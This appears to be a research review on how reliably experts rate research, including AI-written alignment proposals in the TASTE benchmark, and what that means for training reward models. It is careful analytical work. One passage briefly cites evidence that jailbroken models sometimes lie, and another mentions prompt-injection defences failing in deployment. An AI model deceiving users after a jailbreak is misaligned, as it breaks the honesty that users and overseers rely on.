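*PRAIB* (2026) measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was between 0.32 and 0.37 at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, and between 0.18 and 0.26 at NeurIPS. Agreement fell slightly between 2021 and 2025. Huang found no robust trend at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, even though submissions grew about 24-fold. Huang's simulations suggest that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. These estimates may be somewhat low, because the same method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, assuming four reviewers per paper, while the real figure was 26.6%.

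There is less evidence about papers written by AI systems. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated research system whose papers went to volunteer reviewers. For the 95 papers with at least two reviews, the highest and lowest ratings differed by two points on average, or one step on the rating scale. Reviewers at ordinary conferences disagree by a similar amount, so AI authorship did not make reviewers much less consistent. But a two-point gap could mean good or poor reliability, depending on how much the papers differed from one another.

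### How many raters an average needs

When raters' private errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of a single rating:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.34, the value from Bornmann and colleagues, three raters together have a reliability of 1.02 / 1.68, or about 0.61. Reaching 0.9 would take 18 raters. The table also includes a less reliable rating, as in much grant review, and one as reliable as Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS. Its second column gives the chance that two raters prefer the same one of two works if scores follow a normal distribution.

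| Reliability of one rating | Two raters prefer the same work | Reliability with three raters | Raters needed for 0.75 | Raters needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 56% | 0.43 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.34 | 61% | 0.61 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 0.75 | 3 | 9 |

Researchers commonly treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach it. The ratings Baig and colleagues collected took six minutes each. At that pace, 18 raters would take almost two hours of expert time per proposal.

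The formula also casts doubt on Cortes and Lawrence's estimate that only half of the variation in scores was subjective. They thought it fitted well with the 0.55 correlation between the two committees' scores, but those scores were averages over at least three reviewers. If single scores had a reliability of 0.50, averages of three should have correlated at about 0.75. Working backwards from 0.55 gives a single-review reliability of about 0.29. Huang does the same calculation for the 2021 experiment and gets 0.26 with four reviewers per committee, or 0.32 with three.

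A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on a committee discuss the paper and see one another's scores before settling on their own. This makes them agree with each other more than they would with reviewers on another committee, and the model counts the extra agreement as quality. If so, closer to 70% of the variation in a reviewer's score was specific to the reviewer or the committee. A team also should not apply the formula to ratings that experts have already discussed, because the errors in those ratings are no longer independent.

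Low reliability in expert ratings limits how well a reward model can appear to perform. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes this point about any method tested against human reviewers. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.34, a reward model that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all experts would still correlate at only 0.58 (the square root of 0.34) with one expert's ratings. Given two proposals, it would prefer the same one as that expert about 70% of the time. A team that saw 70% agreement might conclude that its reward model was poor, even though all the disagreement came from noise in the expert's ratings.

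A team can train a reward model without paying 18 experts to rate every output, because the model learns from many proposals at once and errors in individual ratings partly cancel out among proposals with similar features. The average rating of a hundred proposals can also be precise with only one rating each, provided that different people rate different proposals. If one person rates all hundred, that person's tastes do not cancel out. High reliability for each output matters more when a team uses expert ratings directly as reward or picks one proposal from a handful.

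### When the works are close in quality

The same raters can have a high ICC on one set of work and a low one on another, because the statistic depends on how much the works differ. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found essentially no agreement, since scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different ones. Erosheva and colleagues replied in *When zero may not be zero* (2021) that the sample contained only applications that the NIH eventually funded. When applications differ little in quality, the ICC can be close to zero even if the reviewers would easily tell them from weak ones.

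The Norwegian data show this effect clearly. Reviewers for the Foundation Dam differed from an application's average score by an average of only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the smallest deviation at any of the four funders. Yet Dam had the lowest single-review ICC, 0.18, because its applications received similar scores. At the Kavli Trust the average deviation was 1.00, but scores varied much more between applications and the ICC was higher, at 0.26. Ranking the funders by ICC would therefore put Dam last, even though its reviewers differed least.

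Erosheva and colleagues' reply shows that a low ICC doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are incompetent, but the ratings are still no more useful for ranking similar work, which funders often have to do. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of NIH grants in which review scores helped predict later results for the top 2% of applications. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, where the NIH usually draws its funding line, the scores had almost no predictive value.

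*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether funding was deserved for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best. Chance agreement explains part of this gap because, as with the NeurIPS committees, two reviewers who reject most applications will agree on many rejections even if they choose at random.

Training on expert ratings can involve even closer comparisons, since Ye and Benton's method compares only proposals that the same model wrote for the same prompt. Suppose raters have a reliability of 0.34 on a broad collection of proposals, and proposals within one of these groups vary half as much in quality (a quarter of the variance). If the raters' independent errors stay the same size, their reliability within the group is about 0.11, and averaging three of them raises it only to 0.28. Ranking two nearly equal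 proposals wrongly does little harm, but the model learns little from the comparison. A team that measures agreement on a mixture of excellent and terrible proposals will overestimate how well its raters can guide this stage of training.

### Agreement and correctness

None of these statistics measures whether reviewers are right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to the number of references, which would make their decisions perfectly consistent but useless. On 24 papers in the 2021 experiment, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. If there was a right decision on each of those papers, one of the unanimous committees got it wrong each time.

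High agreement can also mean that the raters are too similar. Bornmann and colleagues quote the view that it may show an editor has chosen reviewers with too little diversity, making some of them redundant. A generalist and a specialist may disagree because each sees something the other misses. Choosing raters for their agreement would then raise the reliability of their average rating but make it more likely that they all miss the same flaw.

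AI reviewers may also agree because models with similar training make the same mistakes. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models make more consistent decisions than the human committees at NeurIPS did, and shared mistakes could explain that consistency.

Cortes and Lawrence checked the 2014 papers' review scores against the number of citations each paper had received seven years later. Among accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, which suggests that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. However, the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and this narrow range would have weakened any correlation. Citations also measure influence, and researchers may cite an incorrect paper many times.

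Cortes and Lawrence could not show that the committees were right, so they warned against trying to eliminate disagreement. When reviewers' mistakes vary, an unusual paper rejected by one committee still has a chance at another, whereas a shared mistake leads every committee to reject it. Lawrence concludes in his slides, *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, that "inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors", which is also true of errors in rewards.

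Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether agreement is evidence of correctness. They had a language model check the criticisms of 101 papers from the 2021 experiment against the papers. The papers clearly contradicted 18% of the criticisms that were specific enough to check. For example, a reviewer might complain that a paper did not cite a study that it in fact discussed. Criticisms that both committees raised were no more likely to be correct than those that only one raised.

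Liu and colleagues found that the area chairs nevertheless relied heavily on agreement when they explained their decisions. The chairs mentioned 6% of the issues that one reviewer had raised, 27% of those that two had raised, and 57% of those that three or more had raised. They were no more likely to mention an issue if it was correct.

Liu and colleagues had only the final versions of the papers for this check, so a correct criticism could look false if the authors had fixed the problem after the review. Authors were presumably more likely to fix a problem that both committees had raised, which would make correct shared criticisms look false more often than correct criticisms from one committee. Agreement between reviewers may therefore be better evidence that a criticism is correct than the comparison suggests.

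## Rating studies of AI-written research proposals

The most direct evidence on expert ratings of AI-written alignment research comes from TASTE, a benchmark that Baig and colleagues published in August 2026. Ten alignment researchers rated 135 short proposals by Claude Opus 4.6. When two researchers both had a preference between the same two proposals, they agreed 53% of the time before any discussion, barely more often than chance. Agreement reached 77% only on a small set of pairs that Baig and colleagues had selected for having a clear winner.

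### How the researchers rated the proposals

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to fellows in a four-month Anthropic programme. Claude inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. In one question, a team asks what research would help when its defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads) score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in deployment. Claude then wrote 80 proposals for each question. A series of mostly automated filters cut these to three per question, favouring proposals that resembled the human-written ones. The study included 45 questions. The filters probably removed much of the weakest work, leaving proposals that were closer in quality and harder to tell apart.

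The ten researchers came from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, an independent research centre, and had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them rated the three proposals for each question side by side, and could rate proposals as equal. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 overall, scored its general direction and experimental approach separately, and marked their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. They were told to imagine choosing projects for the fellowship and to ignore easily fixed details, such as which model an experiment would use.

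The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, spending about an hour on every five questions, and both members revised their own scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so partners who had simply persuaded each other would not have raised the agreement rate.

### Agreement before and after discussion

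| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and it fell for the rest. Discussion may have helped the researchers recognise which of their opinions other people would share, without making their opinions more accurate in general.

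Even the increase for strong confidence is uncertain, because the 68% comes from 58 preferences. If these were independent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80%, and sampling error alone would often produce a rise about as large as the one from 59%. All seven researchers who had strong-confidence preferences after discussion agreed with the other pair more often on these than on their initial preferences, but six of them had fewer than ten such preferences.

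Baig and colleagues also checked whether discussion did more than add a second opinion. They averaged the initial scores of researchers who were strongly confident before discussion with their partners' initial scores. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, about the same as for the confident researchers alone. They conclude that discussion adds information that averaging does not. However, the researchers could change their confidence after discussion, so the 68% covers a different selection of judgments.

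If scores follow a normal distribution, 53% agreement corresponds to a reliability of about 0.1 for a single rating, compared with about 0.3 in journal peer review. At 0.1, a team would need to average 27 independent ratings to reach the usual reliability threshold of 0.75. These estimates are rough because 53% is not clearly different from chance. Some of the disagreement arose because the proposals were similar in quality, as they would also be in training. Almost three-quarters of overall scores were 2s or 3s, and only 20 of 1,071 were 5s.

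### How TASTE reached 77%

A benchmark needs pairs of proposals in which one is clearly better, so Baig and colleagues kept a preference only if the researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Among proposals for the same question, requiring the two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 preferences to check. A wide gap was not enough on its own, since when researchers with medium confidence scored two proposals at least two points apart after discussion, the other pair of researchers agreed with them 45% of the time.

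To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions, which they could do because each researcher scored everything on the same scale. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs covering 50 of the 135 proposals. In 74 of these pairs, the two proposals answer different questions.

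For many of these 74 proposal pairs, nobody in the other discussion pairs had rated both proposals, so Baig and colleagues simulated a second opinion. Suppose a researcher gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. Baig and colleagues picked one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair for A's question and took that person's score for A, then did the same for B. They counted it as agreement if A's score was higher and ignored the comparison if the scores were equal. When both proposals answered the same question, they compared the label directly with the preferences of the other discussion pair. Agreement was 77% over the 85 proposal pairs they could check in these ways.

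The simulation may slightly underestimate agreement, because the scores for A and B can come from people who differ in leniency. In their summary of the study, Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The 77% figure may also be too high. Four proposals still appear in ten pairs each, and if everyone dislikes one of them, that shared opinion produces agreement on up to ten pairs. Without these four proposals, agreement falls to about 70% on the remaining 52 pairs. The result also depends on which pairs the ten-appearance limit removes. When Baig and colleagues removed pairs at random instead of by their fixed rule, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

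Baig and colleagues also tested their filters on the same ratings that produced the 77%, so the filters might work less well on new ratings. Four of the researchers rated proposals for another 24 questions, which Claude had based on published papers. Agreement was much lower, and Baig and colleagues excluded these ratings because they considered them lower in quality. The different method of writing proposals may have caused the lower agreement, but excluding ratings because of low agreement makes the published figure a less reliable guide to what another team should expect.

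Other researchers sometimes disagreed even when confidence was strong and the gap was wide. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the comparisons with other researchers went against the benchmark's label.

### What the filters would discard in training

TASTE is meant for testing models, the best of which matched 60% of its labels. A test can leave out doubtful cases, but training on the same kind of labels is harder. After discussion, the researchers gave 353 preferences between proposals for the same question. Only 65 of these came with strong confidence, and 19 of those, or about 5% of the total, also had a two-point gap. Rating and discussing the proposals took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or about an hour for each pair in the benchmark and five hours if only its same-question pairs are counted.

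A team could train a reward model on the clear pairs alone and use it to score every proposal. The team would lose little by leaving out the other 95% if the researchers' preferences on those pairs were mostly noise. But a model in training produces many proposals of similar quality, and the reward model would have to rank them after learning only from large differences. The team would also struggle to check these rankings, because experts hardly agree on close pairs. Counting pairs from different questions overstates how much useful data the team has, because a researcher may prefer a proposal partly for addressing a more important question. The model being trained does not choose its questions.

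The confidence filter also affects whose judgment the labels represent. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, including one who supplied 38, and four supplied none. A reward model trained on these labels would therefore learn mostly from three people. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that even their ten researchers, from two organisations, may not represent the field. Researchers are also presumably less confident about unfamiliar ideas, so a filter for strong confidence is likely to remove some of the most original proposals.

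### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 summarise 129 disagreements and assign each a main cause, so the share of disagreements attributed to each cause is approximate.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would happen, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
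| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from misreadings, confusing text or gaps in knowledge, and more time or better writing might prevent many of these. Another 44% come from different expectations and priorities, which are harder to resolve. In one discussion, two researchers disagreed about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model. One thought it was the natural first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a proposal that built on evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They understood each other's reasons and kept their rankings, although the first researcher ended up giving both proposals a 3.

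Baig and colleagues suggest assigning raters to narrower areas of expertise, since the researchers sometimes rated proposals outside their own. This could reduce disagreement that comes from different expectations about particular techniques, but it would probably not settle how to weigh novelty against tractability. The Norwegian grant reviews also give some reason to doubt that narrower expertise would help, because specialists disagreed with one another slightly more than general panel members did.

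One reader objected publicly that about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, was too little for the researchers to form a considered opinion. A related complaint in the same exchange was that the people could discuss their ratings while the models could not. One of the authors agreed that TASTE actually compares models with pairs of researchers after a discussion, and pointed out that each label came from two people working for less than an hour.

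The proposals were only about 280 words long, so ten minutes was enough to read one several times, though not to search the literature. In another comparison by Baig and colleagues, researchers chose between human-written and AI-written proposals of about 500 words. The researchers picked each kind about half the time, but they also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result is weak evidence about which proposals were better. Baig and colleagues concluded that the researchers would have needed more time and a discussion stage.

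Baig and colleagues also ran a small blind test at a real selection meeting in December 2025. They chose two proposals from 40 that a language model had written and entered them alongside proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. Two proposals are weak evidence, but the one ranked 37th shows that hand-picked AI work can look average to experts who have up to half an hour to read it. Baig and colleagues attribute this partly to the quality of the proposal and partly to the limits of quick review.

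Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more tractable and more important. The researchers who rated the proposals tended to prefer those that the models considered more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and less tractable. Their preferences were only weakly related to the models' judgments of importance, possibly because the models judge importance poorly. An earlier, larger study also found a preference for novelty over practicality.

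### Blind ratings of human and AI ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared AI-written ideas with ideas from experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. They recruited 49 researchers to propose new prompting methods, ways of instructing a language model to improve its answers. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed methods on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 researchers then rated them without knowing which came from people.

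On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.6 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8. The AI ideas also scored somewhat higher for excitement, though not in every statistical test, and there was no clear difference in feasibility or overall quality. Most of the human writers came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the human ideas were not their best work. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but the study is still informative about the raters.

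The reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each idea, about five times the solo reading time in TASTE, but they did not agree with each other much more than TASTE's researchers did. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half's scores separated them the same way. They did 56.1% of the time, compared with 66.0% for the repeated reviews at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for language-model papers at ICLR 2024. Si and colleagues think agreement was lower because their reviewers had no experimental results to judge. The low agreement despite the longer reading time weakens the objection that TASTE's researchers would have agreed if they had had more time.

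The reviewers' novelty scores did contain some information. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed them and estimated a reliability of 0.42 for an idea's average score across two to four reviews, with a wide 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.61.

Several smaller studies report much better agreement. In *More Than Can Be Said* (2026), two professors rated 26 AI-written proposals on predicting the course of cancer and reached a weighted kappa of 0.75. The proposals came from two systems and covered one narrow field, so the professors' agreement could reflect an obvious difference between the systems. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two experts compared AI-written proposals with reference proposals and agreed on 12 of 15 pairs about likely impact and 13 of 15 about originality. With so few pairs, even agreement on 13 of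 15 is compatible with a true agreement rate of little more than 60%. Two raters with similar backgrounds may also agree more than two researchers drawn from a wider group.

Agreement was much lower in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), where three graduate students judged each pair of proposals. When they compared a trained model's proposals with ones derived from published papers, all three agreed on only 5% to 12% of pairs, depending on the criterion. If each had chosen a win, a tie or a loss at random, they would have all agreed on about 11% of pairs.

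In the ratings collected in 2024, reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. Giving feasibility little weight might be reasonable, since a dull project is not worth doing even if it is feasible, but it may also lead reviewers to approve plans that disappoint when somebody tries them.

### Ratings before and after the research

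In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this by having researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 19 written by people and 24 by the AI agent. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. New reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then rated the papers and code.

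| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, plan | Human ideas, result | AI ideas, plan | AI ideas, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as plans, but lower on all four once researchers had carried them out. Their scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas. The final differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study does not show that the AI ideas were worse. The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by almost two points. Chance explains a little of that fall, because the AI ideas in this study happened to have scored about half a point higher for expected effectiveness than those in the 2024 study as a whole.

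Many reviewers of the plans had assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea was "pretty hard to predict" and would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed that projects lacked comparisons with established methods or needed a lot of computing power, problems that reviewers of the plans had almost entirely overlooked.

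Reviewers gave some AI ideas credit for work that was unlikely to be done. One plan called for native speakers and cultural experts to evaluate a model's answers, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the plan had a language model judge the answers instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations in this way from six AI ideas and no human ideas. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without these six, and the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores. Another AI plan called for a dataset that did not exist.

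Beyond these averages, Si and colleagues found little sign that a plan's rating predicted which ideas within each group would turn out best. The correlation between a plan's overall score and its result's overall score was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement scores on AI ideas, it was −0.32, so the plans that excited reviewers most tended to produce less exciting results.

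With so few ideas, the correlations are very uncertain. For the overall scores of AI ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.3. Noise in the ratings would also have pulled the measured correlations toward zero. Suppose the average ratings have a reliability of 0.4 for plans, close to Yu and colleagues' estimate for novelty, and 0.6 for results. Even if the best plans always gave the best results, the measured correlation would then be only about 0.5. A correlation that high is compatible with the data for human ideas but not for AI ideas. This suggests that ratings of the AI plans predicted the ratings of their results weakly at best.

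*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested predictions against benchmark results instead of reviewers' opinions. Twenty-five experts saw two research ideas, such as two jailbreaking methods, and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. A language model trained for this task got 64.4% of the NLP comparisons right and beat the experts by a large margin. Experts thus seem to find it difficult to predict results even when the results are easy to measure.

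The fall in the AI ideas' scores is an example of an error that reviewers share, which averaging their ratings cannot remove. Before anyone did the research, reviewers rated the AI ideas an average of 1.2 points above the human ideas for expected effectiveness, but that advantage disappeared once the results came in. A model trained on those early ratings would have learned to write plans like the AI agent's, including plans for impressive studies that nobody would fund. The ratings of the finished projects are also opinions, but the reviewers who gave them had seen the experiments.

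Alignment proposals may differ from the ones Si and colleagues studied, which were all for prompting methods, whose value depends largely on whether they beat existing methods. Many of TASTE's proposals are instead for experiments to test whether a particular risk is real or which of several explanations is correct, and a negative answer can be as useful as a positive one. Raters of these proposals need to guess less about how the experiment will turn out, but they still have to judge whether it is practical and whether its result would settle the question. Baig and colleagues did not have the proposals carried out, so TASTE cannot show whether the ones the researchers preferred would have led to better research. AI agents could now run many such experiments without a hundred hours of human work on each, but experts would still have to judge how useful the results were.

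## Experiments on independent rating and discussion

A team that collects expert ratings must decide whether the experts should talk to one another. In TASTE, researchers who discussed proposals in pairs ended up no closer to the views of the other pair. That was one small study, but researchers have been experimenting with group judgment since the 1950s.

### What raters gain and lose by conferring

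Averaging works best when raters' errors are independent, and a conversation can lead them to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors, the typical error of an average of k ratings is:

error of the average = error of one rating × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

If each rater is typically wrong by one point and a conversation raises the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.5, the error of a four-person average rises from 0.50 to 0.79. Even sixteen raters in the same conversation would only reduce it to 0.73.

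But discussion can also reduce each rater's own error. One rater may have misread the method, and another may know that an earlier paper already tried it. Such problems caused about a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE. In the example above, conferring helps a panel of four if it reduces each person's error by more than 37%. For sixteen raters, the reduction must exceed 66%, because they lose more by giving up their independence. Discussion therefore makes more sense in small panels than in large ones.

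After a discussion, raters may agree more with the people they talked to, agree more with people they did not talk to, or come closer to the right answer. These outcomes are easy to confuse. Suppose two pairs of experts rate a proposal that is worth 3 points, and in each pair one expert gives it a 2 and the other a 4. After discussion, the first pair settles on 2 and the second on 4. The experts in each pair now agree, but the pairs' averages, which were the same before discussion, are two points apart. If both pairs had instead been impressed by an impractical plan and settled on 4, all four experts would agree on a rating that is one point too high.

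### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a way for experts to learn from one another without meeting. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes it as a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback between them. The first seven participants included four economists and an electronics engineer. They estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

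In a Delphi exercise, each expert first answers the question alone. The organiser then tells everyone the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, without giving names. Experts whose answers lie outside that range can defend or revise them. The version in Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) has four rounds of questionnaires. The group's answer is the median of the final round, whether or not every expert agrees with it.

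*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains these rules as remedies for three faults of meetings. The people who talk most have the most influence, though they don't necessarily know more. Much of the talk serves personal or group interests instead of helping to solve the problem, and members feel pressure to conform.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a later version that lets experts talk. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* illustrates the steps. Participants look into the question and score it privately. They then discuss their reasoning, mainly to share information and clear up ambiguous wording, without pressure to reach a consensus. Afterwards they score the question privately again, and the organiser combines the second scores mathematically. For numerical questions, participants give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, which helps limit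 overconfidence.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tried the protocol in natural resource management, which often relies on informal and largely untested ways of consulting experts. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes running peer review the same way.

### Questions with known answers

Dalkey tested Delphi in 1968, mostly on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They answered questions whose answers they could estimate but did not know, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Feedback about the group's answers changed the median on 140 of 220 questions, and the new median was more accurate in 64% of those cases. Asking people to think again without feedback produced no improvement.

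Dalkey's explanation is that people who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than those who changed it. In an invented example, the right answer is 100. Three people who keep their answers average 110, and two who change theirs start with an average of 160, so the group's average is 130. When the two move to 130, the group's average falls to 118. The group's answer improves because the less accurate people moved, even though nobody learned anything about the question.

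Face-to-face discussion did worse than anonymous feedback, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ten graduate students answered half of 20 questions in discussion groups of five and the other half through questionnaires with anonymous feedback. The questionnaire answer was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on seven.

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) found a large benefit from discussion. They asked 5,180 people at a live event eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then took one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions, and finally everyone answered all eight alone again. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 initial individual answers. On questions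 the groups did not discuss, second answers were less than 3% better than first answers.

This result is easier to reconcile with Dalkey's than it seems, because a single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' initial answers. The advantage appeared only when Navajas and colleagues averaged several groups. They found that discussion made people within a group more alike but pushed the groups further apart, while reducing the error that the groups had in common. An invented example shows how these effects combine:

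| | Error all groups share | Typical error specific to a group | Total error, one group | Total error, average of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| After discussion | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.12 | 0.71 |

Discussion can therefore lower agreement with outsiders and still improve accuracy, if a team averages the answers from several separate discussions. Averaging second answers from people in different groups, instead of from whole groups, reduced the error by a further 26%.

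Alignment ratings need less shared error, but these experiments do not show that discussion would reduce it in that setting. In a lab version of the experiment, participants reported that they mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. Good arguments usually lead towards the truth when the question is the height of a tower, but alignment researchers may start with the same mistaken assumption and find more arguments for it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites research in which the effect of deliberation depended on how biased people were to begin with.

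Predicting whether published findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the study is closer to judging research, and the predictions can be checked. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used the IDEA protocol for such predictions in social science, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* cites evidence that they can be accurate. Accurate predictions alone don't show that the discussion stage improved them. Also, a large part of rating alignment proposals is judging whether the work is worth doing, and a finding can replicate without having been worth investigating.

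### Panels that judge research proposals

In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) measured agreement within and between discussion groups. They divided 42 experienced scientists into four panels modelled on NIH panels and gave them 25 real grant applications for cancer research. Three reviewers on a panel scored each application in advance. The panel then spent about 15 minutes discussing each application in the better-scoring half, and the reviewers gave final scores. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

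| | Before discussion, all applications | Before discussion, only those later discussed | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers on the same panel | 0.09 | −0.22 | 0.55 |
| Different panels | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

Agreement within panels rose sharply after discussion. Pier and colleagues report that agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to 0.10, but the 0.23 figure includes applications that no panel discussed. For the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels was close to zero before and after discussion. All 25 applications eventually won funding, as did those in the 2018 NIH study, so they were probably hard to rank.

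There is better evidence that the panels moved apart on the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. The gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points on a nine-point scale, an increase of borderline statistical significance. We would expect roughly this increase if each panel had adopted one member's initial opinion instead of averaging three, because the private error would then be √3, or about 1.7, times as large.

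Recordings of the meetings show how scores converged. In one case, all three reviewers had announced a final score of 4 (lower is better) when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. All three changed their scores to 5. The chair may have been right, but a panel with a different chair might have kept the 4. Panels whose members challenged one another's scores more often also changed their scores more often, though four panels are too few to establish a pattern.

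Other funders' data also give little reason to expect much from discussion. A Finnish study cited by Pier and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications, and found that discussion did not make the scores more reliable. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers' independent scores in the European Union's Marie Curie programme already agreed closely with one another and with the consensus, so there was little disagreement for a meeting to resolve.

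None of these studies measured accuracy, because nobody knew the correct score for an application. Dalkey doubted whether value judgments could be accurate, but suggested ways to check whether a group is at least estimating something real. One check is whether two similar groups reach similar judgments and move in the same direction after feedback. The pairs in TASTE and the panels in Pier and colleagues' study did not clearly pass this test. They may have been judging work too similar in quality for the test to be fair, but the results show no sign that discussion brought the groups closer to a common answer.

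### How other people's opinions change a rating

Raters change their scores even when nobody gives them an argument. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to review 47 short research proposals. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented and attributed to other anonymous reviewers. Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of these reviews, usually by one point and almost always towards the invented scores. Nobody changed their score in the 30 control reviews, which didn't show invented scores.

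For reviewers who had given a middling score, the invented scores were randomly set higher or lower, so adjusting a rating towards them added only noise. Real scores from colleagues contain information, and taking them into account could make a rating more accurate. The experiment shows how readily experts respond to other scores, but not whether responding to real ones would improve their ratings.

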